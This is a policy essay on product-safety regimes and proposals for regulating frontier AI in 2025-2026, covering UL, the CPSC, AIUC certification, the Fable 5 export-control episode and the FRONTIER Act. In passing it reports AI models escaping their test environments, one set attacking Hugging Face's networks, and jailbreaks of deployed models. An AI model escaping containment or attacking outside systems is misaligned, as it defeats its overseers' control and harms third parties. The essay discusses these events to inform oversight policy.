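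UL's committees can be slow too. In December 2021, Commission staff attended a committee meeting on numerous proposals to strengthen the e-bike standard. By June 2026, the committee still hadn't voted on them. Manufacturers have a reason to delay, since they sit on such committees and would bear the cost of stricter tests, but ordinary disagreement between engineers could also cause delays.

Standards bodies also charge for their documents, often hundreds of dollars a copy, to fund their work. Once a legislature or agency makes a standard binding, people may have to pay to read the law. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that a nonprofit could post standards that governments had made into law, because its noncommercial posting was fair use. Binding rules can also go out of date. The Commission's hair dryer rule refers to particular editions of UL's standards, and the agency has to change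 the rule to require a later one.

Anyone can print a fake mark. UL puts holograms on some labels and works with customs officers to catch counterfeits, but buyers can't easily tell a copied mark from a real one. In 2016 UL tested 400 counterfeit iPhone chargers, and all but three failed basic safety tests. Private laboratories have no power to seize such goods, so the system needs someone who does.

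### The Commission in 2025 and 2026

On April 30, 2025, the Commission voted 3–2 to propose the battery rule. Acting Chairman Peter Feldman had wanted to send it to White House reviewers first, but lost that vote, according to National Law Review's *CPSC Advances Lithium-Ion Battery Safety Standard*. In May, President Trump removed the three Democratic commissioners. A court briefly reinstated them in June, and the agency submitted the rule for publication again on June 20. It withdrew the rule within days without explanation, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *CPSC Takes Another Step to Advance Draft Rule on Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2025).

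The Supreme Court let the removals take effect in July 2025 while the lawsuit continued. Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld them in September 2026. The other remaining commissioner resigned in August 2025, leaving Feldman alone on a body designed for five. Mondaq's *No Quorum No More?* (2026) explains that the Commission normally needs three members to conduct business, or two for up to six months. Before the resignation, the two commissioners had delegated nearly all their authority to the chairman.

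Feldman used that authority in June 2026 to propose the battery rule, which is based on the same three UL standards. The public had until August 24 to comment. Mondaq's guide to the agency noted in May that no court had ruled on whether the delegation was legal, so companies that oppose the rule may also be able to argue that Feldman lacked the authority to propose it. That risk should be smaller if the full Commission votes on the final version. The Commission regained a quorum on September 8, when CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) announced the arrival of a third member. In November, Trump nominated Feldman for the permanent chairmanship and a new seven-year term.

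The agency has also shrunk. Its budget request for fiscal 2026 covered 459 employees, down from about 545 two years earlier. The administration also proposed moving its work into the Department of Health and Human Services, which would require an act of Congress. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026) reports that former staff fear the agency is weaker than ever.

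The agency's leaders point to increased enforcement. Brien Lorenze, then its executive director and now a commissioner, told senators in June that monthly recalls had risen 73% and public warnings issued without a company's cooperation had risen 159%, according to Mondaq's *Senate Begins Process To Approve Nominations Of Potential Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026). However, these warnings don't get consumers refunds, and the rise in recalls could reflect either better policing or more dangerous products. Enforcement also can't replace the slower work of research and standards, through which the agency helped end the hair dryer deaths.

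### Certificates and insurance for AI agents

A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to repeat Merrill's arrangement for AI. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including one of Anthropic's founders, according to Fortune (2025). It combines a standard, audits and insurance for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as handling a customer's refund. Some insurers have instead moved away from covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. As in 1892, a threat to withhold coverage could give companies a reason to accept inspection.

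Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 requirements in AIUC's standard, under six headings: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The standard covers risks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. According to a press release from Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an outside auditor collects evidence about the practices of the company seeking certification. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, has obtained both the certificate and insurance. In Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, AIUC's chief executive lists the main risks as made-up answers, unauthorized actions, leaked data and security flaws.

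Other certificates mainly cover management. Under ISO 42001, an international standard from 2023, auditors check how an organization assesses and oversees its AI systems. A company can pass without its model achieving any particular score on a safety test.

Zeltser thinks the value of AIUC's certificate will depend on its structure, its governance and whether the market accepts it. Governance is the obvious weak point, since AIUC owns the standard, tests against it, issues the certificates and has a business interest in the insurance. UL also writes standards and sells tests, but OSHA can withdraw its recognition, and no federal agency supervises AIUC in that way. (The FRONTIER Act would have the government license private verifiers, known as independent verification organizations, for frontier developers.)

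Insurance may also work less well for AI agents than it did for wiring. Fire insurers could learn from many separate fires, but thousands of agents may run on the same model and fail together. AIUC acknowledged the risk of such correlated behavior in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. An insurer's losses also stop at the policy limit. If it covers an agent for $50 million, it pays the same whether the agent does $50 million or $50 billion of damage, so it has little financial reason to test for the larger disaster.

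## Drug-style approval for AI models

People have been proposing an FDA for AI since at least 2017. In May 2026 a White House adviser took up the idea, and four weeks later the president denied any plan for mandatory licensing. Ten days later, his administration forced one of the world's most capable models off the market.

### From algorithms to frontier models

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, made the best-known early case for this approach in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He focused on systems that learn from data, such as the software in self-driving cars. The makers of these systems often can't predict or explain what they do, so an injured person may struggle to prove in court who was at fault. He proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by complexity and danger, set disclosure rules, and keep the riskiest ones off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. This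 resembles the FDA's system for medical devices more than its system for drugs, because simple algorithms would need little review.

At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said AI systems should go through a safety review like the FDA's before companies deployed them widely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses.

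That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law. Under it, developers of advanced general-purpose models would need a license from an independent oversight body. To qualify, they would have to have programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. The license would depend on having those programs, whereas the FDA decides whether to approve each drug based on its test results.

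### A bill with tests but no pass mark

Two years later, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

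Developers would have to take part in the program and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). The department would run standardized, classified tests, including attempts by experts to get around the model's safeguards. Where feasible, it would arrange classified assessments by outside evaluators.

The tests would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers attacks on critical infrastructure, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and scheming, in which a system deceives the people who run it. It also covers a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which seems hard to measure in a laboratory. The definition of loss of control includes any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", so it would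 seem to cover even a chatbot that offered a customer a forbidden discount.

Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and publishing its weights would count as deployment. Violators would pay at least $1 million per day of violation, with no upper limit.

But the bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests. The developer would receive a report on the risks afterwards, and the department would have no express power to block the model because of a bad report. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that did very badly in the tests, though the department might insist on finishing them first, since the bill doesn't define what counts as taking part. This is not premarket approval by Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because permission to release doesn't depend on the results.

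The senators left that decision for later. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system, which could include certification or licensing. It would also have to develop options, "including potential nationalization", in case AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Gathering evidence before choosing a pass mark makes sense when nobody knows what the mark should be, but 360 days is not long to gather that evidence.

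LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) shows that the Senate sent the bill to committee the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. A later, much larger bill from Senator Blackburn's office has sections with matching titles on the testing program and the penalties.

### Mythos and the executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* quotes Anthropic as saying the model could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (ones the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with financial executives, and OpenAI soon gave its own selected group a preview of a model with similar abilities.

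The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit, already tested some models before release under agreements with developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in early May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed earlier. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* reported that the center had done 40 evaluations and had a staff of about 30.

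On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested going further. According to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he said the administration might create a process under which developers released such models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Out of Control recounts that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, soon backed away from the comparison, promising that the president would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy".

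The administration planned to sign an order on May 21 but withdrew it at the last minute after technology executives objected. According to CSIS, government access to models would have been voluntary even under that draft. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version allowed 30 days.

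President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on June 2. Under the order, agencies would develop a classified benchmark for how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models scored high enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section setting out this process authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

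The NSA's threshold only identifies the models the government wants to examine, and the order sets no standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. It is as if the FDA had rules for deciding what counts as a drug but none for approving one. The benchmark also leaves out biological and chemical weapons, which developers' own safety frameworks cover.

### Eighteen days off the market

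In June Anthropic launched one new model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the public version, Fable 5, sent queries on some topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure.

On June 12, Anthropic received a government letter directing it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

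The Commerce Department did not publish its legal basis either. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the department was probably relying on export regulations, which count giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States as an export. Under those rules, the department can send one company a letter that imposes a license requirement immediately, without public comment. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to restrict access to an AI model.

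It isn't clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because the rules had not traditionally covered it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also casts doubt on the legal theory.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a serious jailbreak (a way past the model's safeguards) and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Reports identified the partner as Amazon. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and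 fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over an attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk".

Anthropic says the US government also helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If so, the company had already done much of what the June order invited developers to do, but it still lost its product ten days after the order. The FDA can withdraw a drug too, but except in an emergency it must first give the company notice and a chance for a hearing.

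On June 26 the government let selected government organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, after what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff. By then Anthropic had added guardrails and agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported. Fable returned on July 1, though some users soon complained that it had got worse.

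### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Also on June 26, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* attributes the limited release to a government request. Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI launched the model the next day.

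The action against Anthropic resembled a recall, since customers were already using the product. The OpenAI case was more like premarket approval, and even more like NHTSA's step-by-step permission for Zoox's robotaxis, though Zoox went through an exemption process that Congress had written into law. OpenAI waited only 13 days, far less time than a drug review takes, but longer waits could do harm, as they have for drugs.

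By August 1, the White House had finished the voluntary framework that the June order required, but it then declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which covers matters such as how the government protects a developer's secrets. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

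Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, because a published hacking benchmark might help attackers, and developers could train their models to score well on it. The FDA also keeps much of a pending drug application confidential, but it publishes guidance on the kind of evidence companies need. The White House could publish equivalent guidance without revealing the test questions.

### The White House accord

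On September 29 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models, form an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

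The accord neither appoints a common auditor nor chooses a test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. After a White House meeting on December 3, the companies had until December 31 to set up their internal teams and hire auditors, and until January 31 to have minimum internal standards in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company will therefore have an outside auditor checking controls that the company itself designed. This arrangement is weaker than California's SB 53, which at least makes compliance a legal duty.

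The accord calls for companies to ensure that their models don't hack into other systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed before the accord that models had got beyond their test environments. These incidents happened during the developers' own testing, which the June order doesn't cover because it provides for government access only shortly before release. The FDA, by contrast, can stop human drug trials before they begin. The nearest equivalent for AI is a list of ten voluntary practices that three federal agencies published on October 16. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that, under these practices, developers should assess the risks before they start training or testing a model, and go ahead only when their leaders are satisfied.

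### Too much power or too little

Many critics think that the administration created a licensing system while denying that it had done so. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) opposes FDA-style approval of AI but argues that a formal system would at least make decisions on technical grounds, explain them publicly and let companies appeal. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private without a published standard.

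*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reaches much the same conclusion. It warns that a president could favor a friend's company or punish a critic's, and it treats the directive against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI's agreement two weeks later fits that theory, but OpenAI might have agreed anyway. A separate objection is that approving models in advance would restrict free speech.

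Other critics think the government has too little power. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), written before the action against Anthropic, argues that a voluntary system can't bind a developer that doesn't want to take part. It acknowledges that a model is harder to test than a drug with a known formula, but argues that cybersecurity is an exception, since a model either exploits a particular flaw or doesn't. It therefore proposes making the review mandatory.

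That is a good argument for measuring cyber abilities, and cybersecurity is probably the best place to start. But the dispute over Fable was about whether its safeguards were good enough and how much harm a person could do by getting past them. A benchmark of what the model can do without safeguards wouldn't settle either question.

The directive showed that the government can sometimes bind an unwilling developer, but only in a roundabout way. Export controls restrict foreigners, so if Anthropic could have checked nationality, it could have kept selling Fable to Americans, including American criminals. They are also little use against a foreign developer releasing its own model, or against copies that people have already downloaded. An article in War on the Rocks adds that unpredictable pauses may push customers toward cheaper Chinese models, and calls for a review agency created by statute.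 Anthropic also wants the government to have a statutory power to block unsafe models. (The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act are one attempt to write such a power into law.)

So the government could stop a release by a cooperative American company, but developers had no general duty to seek its approval, and there was no public standard for granting it.

| | New drugs | Frontier models in 2026 |
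|---|---|---|
| Must the developer apply? | Yes | No, though officials may intervene |
| What evidence is required? | Well-controlled trials, with public guidance | None by law; the government's cyber benchmark is classified |
| What is the standard for release? | Effective, with benefits that outweigh the risks | None published |
| Who decides? | The FDA | The NSA director decides which models are covered; the Commerce Department and the White House imposed the restrictions |
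| Can the developer challenge a refusal? | Yes, at a hearing and then in court | The voluntary framework has no known appeal; Anthropic negotiated privately |
| Can the government withdraw the product? | Yes, under a process set by Congress | It did so once, through export controls |

The most serious omission is the link between evidence and permission that makes drug companies run expensive trials. Anthropic and its outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, but nobody had told the company what result would be good enough. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) argues that even if the directive was justified, officials had to improvise with powers that Congress hadn't designed for AI. The directive imposed some of the burdens of drug approval without giving developers a clear reason to produce better evidence.

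The American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would supply some of what is missing by requiring developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial changes. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological risks, and that developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

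*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) suggests a similar default, under which safety audits would count as approved after a set time. This protects companies from a slow or hostile agency. But drug law had a similar default until 1962, and it nearly let thalidomide onto the American market.

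## Bills for minimum AI safety standards

Most of the AI safety bills proposed in 2026 would not make developers wait for the government's permission. Several build on laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But a safety floor also has to ensure that the framework is good enough.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature originally passed a version that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought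 the law close to California's. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, whose main addition, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, is a requirement for independent third-party audits.

None of the three sets a level of safety. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law from the advocacy group ARI, calls the state laws necessary steps but points out that they don't guarantee that a company's framework is adequate. An audit doesn't help much with this if the auditor can only check whether the company follows its own framework.

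Other states may copy the approach. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that a Republican legislator in Utah plans to bring back a bill that would require companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered topics from workforce development to international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. They then split up the draft and, on July 23, introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight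 of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives divides developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any size, if it has trained or started training a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
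| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on the risks of models it uses internally |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether its safety practices are adequate |

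The frameworks, audits and IVO reviews concern catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

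A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. The bill lists subjects that the rules must cover, such as how a developer sets its risk thresholds and protects its model weights, but it doesn't set the thresholds or tell the Under Secretary how strict to be. The requirements could therefore set a real safety floor or do little more than list topics for developers to address. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the rulemaking power "narrow".

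The drafting also has a gap. Trahan's summary treats these minimum requirements as binding on every framework, but the section that requires developers to write a framework doesn't mention them, and the penalties in that section apply only to violations of that section. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence. Without that sentence, a developer could argue that it can't be fined for a framework that falls short of the federal rules.

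### One company under the Act

An imaginary company, Calder, with $7 billion in revenue and $15 billion in AI spending over the past three years, would be a very large developer, so all the duties in the table would apply. Calder would have to publish its framework and hire an auditor within a year of enactment. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the audit's result.

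Calder commits in its framework not to release a model capable of helping an amateur make a biological weapon unless the safeguards block at least 95% of dangerous requests in testing. The safeguards on its new model block 96%. The auditor checks that Calder ran the promised test and reports that the company has followed its framework.

The IVO has to decide whether 95% is good enough. If each dangerous request has an independent 4% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 times has a 56% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a trick that works once may well work again, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The IVO recommends that Calder also look for people who keep trying, and that it close their accounts.

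The IVO must report to Calder and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. Calder has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO has another seven days to give its opinion of the answer. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Calder must send the Under Secretary a response that includes this opinion, and publish the report with sensitive parts removed.

Suppose Calder refuses to close accounts because it thinks doing so would drive away too many customers. The IVO finds this response inadequate, and Calder reports the finding to the government as required. Calder has then failed the Act's central test but hasn't broken the law. The Act would fine Calder up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire an IVO, withholding records, or making late or misleading reports, but not for having inadequate safeguards. Bad publicity might change Calder's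 mind. Otherwise, it can keep selling the model unless the risk is imminent.

A coffee grinder that fails a laboratory's tests doesn't get the laboratory's mark. Under the July bill, Calder has no mark to lose.

The requirement to hire an IVO may also take effect late, because it starts a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to take on work. If the Under Secretary took six months to write the rules and another six to license an IVO, Calder would not have to hire one until two years after enactment. New models came out every few months in 2026, so several could come out before then.

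### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO judges whether Calder has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The FDA applies a similar test to drugs, but it has trial results for the benefits and the common harms, whereas an IVO would have to estimate the chance of disasters that have never happened.

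Suppose Calder's model would produce $20 billion in benefits and the disaster would cost $1 trillion. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree on the chance of disaster, with one estimating 1% and the other 3%. The expected loss is $10 billion at 1%, so the model passes, but $30 billion at 3%, so it fails.

The test would also let a developer skip precautions that cost far less than the losses they would prevent. If the chance of disaster were 1% and Calder could halve it by spending $50 million, the spending would prevent $5 billion in expected losses. But Calder could pass the test without it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The test would let a more useful model be more dangerous, too. The Under Secretary might be able to correct this in the rules for IVOs, which must include minimum requirements for their assessments.

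Each applicant for an IVO license proposes its own benchmarks and methods for measuring risk, and the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate. Two licensed IVOs could therefore hold similar models to different standards. Electrical laboratories also compete, but they all test coffee grinders against the same published standard.

### Emergency orders

If an IVO concludes that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral.

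Suppose a way around Calder's safeguards starts spreading online, and people use it to get instructions for growing a pathogen. The secretary could issue a provisional order restricting all or part of the model's use, for example by requiring Calder to block biology questions from everyone except verified researchers. Calder would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this if the danger was too urgent.

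A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. Calder has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary must issue a final order, with written findings, before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding each time. Violating an order could cost Calder up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

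Calder couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except by arguing that the law was unconstitutional. The government's restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model lasted 18 days, so the entire dispute could have taken place under a provisional order without a judge ruling on it. But Anthropic would have received a written explanation, the conditions for lifting the order, and the right to a hearing. These orders would also become the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so they couldn't use export controls for that purpose.

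The word "imminent" matters a lot, and the bill defines it badly. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But a catastrophic risk is only a material and foreseeable chance of disaster, so a chance that exists today could count as "present" even if the disaster is years away. A secretary who read the definition that way could act against Calder as soon as the IVO found its safeguards inadequate. A court might reject this reading because it would make "imminent" almost meaningless.

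### Supporters and critics

Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the bill's greatest strength is its flexibility, because private experts can keep revising their methods, whereas technical standards that Congress wrote into a statute would soon be out of date. He traces the bill's approach to a 2023 proposal by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government would set goals and licensed private regulators would compete to meet them.

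King also expects competition to make IVOs better, because developers will avoid slow or incompetent ones, but developers may also avoid strict ones. The bill's main protection against lenient IVOs is that the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had pointed out the problem and the developer ignored it. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO might keep its license for years before anyone noticed. Victims of a catastrophe couldn't sue it for carelessness either, since the bill makes IVOs immune except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. ARI argues that immunity is tolerable only while the government does the same examinations itself.

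Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants the NSA to review models before release, doubts that private testers can replace the government. He said in November that they lacked the capacity and the security clearances, according to MeriTalk. The objection is strongest for weapons, because the most useful information about a threat is often classified.

King himself wants two changes to the thresholds. A developer is "very large" only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so a research company with nothing to sell yet could spend well over $10 billion and escape the IVO requirement. (With less than $50 million in revenue, it wouldn't even need a framework.) And the Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so some dangerous models will fall outside the law if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation.

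Other critics object to what the sponsors left out. The July bill lacks the June draft's protection for employees who report wrongdoing. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* counts this among the bill's main faults. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds the omission odd because the bill creates a confidential channel for any member of the public to report an incident. An employee could use it, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing them for doing so.

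Another LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, objects that only a line in the definitions creates the Under Secretary's job. The June draft would have given much of this work to CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that already tests models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft would have written the center into law, with a director to oversee evaluations. By King's account, the draft also authorized $100 million a year for it through fiscal 2029. The July bill never mentions CAISI, and developers' fees are meant to cover only the cost of registering them. The Under Secretary's office would therefore need staff and another source of money to write the three sets of rules required within 180 days.

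A third omission is containment during testing. The July text requires a framework to address the theft of model weights, but doesn't specifically require it to cover keeping a model inside its test environment. This gap became obvious when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, responded by calling for rules on containing models during testing.

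Even so, some people who had disliked the June draft favored the bill. Bullock, a lawyer who had thought the draft harmful overall because of its effect on state laws, called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had also disliked the draft but favored the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, praised the bill too but wanted the government to be able to act before a catastrophe was imminent.

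### Trahan's revision

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still not public. The revised bill would leave stricter state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to help build their next models. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

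Adding corrective orders is the most important change for a safety floor. Under the July bill, the government has very few options between reading a damning report on Calder and declaring an emergency. If a corrective order lets officials tell Calder to close those accounts and fine it for refusing, the IVO's test becomes a minimum that Calder has to meet, but not much changes if the order only requires Calder to write a better plan. The final wording will have to settle what officials can order and whether Calder can keep selling the model while it appeals.

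### Other proposals

Also on November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes required frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties, and emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and that outsiders should check the work. This is a little like drug approval, though the announcement doesn't propose that the government approve each model. The sponsors were still asking for advice on the text, so it is too early to tell how demanding the requirements would be.

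ARI's blueprint is more specific about who sets the standards. Each developer would still write its own framework, but the government would set binding standards for five kinds of risk: weapons capable of mass casualties, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. The regulator would update the standards on a fixed cycle and could cite one company's stronger safeguards as a reason to demand more of the others. The blueprint would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

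These standards could rise but not fall. ARI wants to end a system in which developers can revise their own safety commitments at will. But the government may get a standard wrong. In 1997 NHTSA made an airbag test easier because the old one had led carmakers to install bags that killed children. A strict ban on weakening standards could have blocked that change. ARI does allow the regulator to relax a technical requirement as long as the public gets no less protection than before. NHTSA could have met that condition by showing that gentler bags were safer overall, but it would have had to prove this while the existing bags were still killing children.

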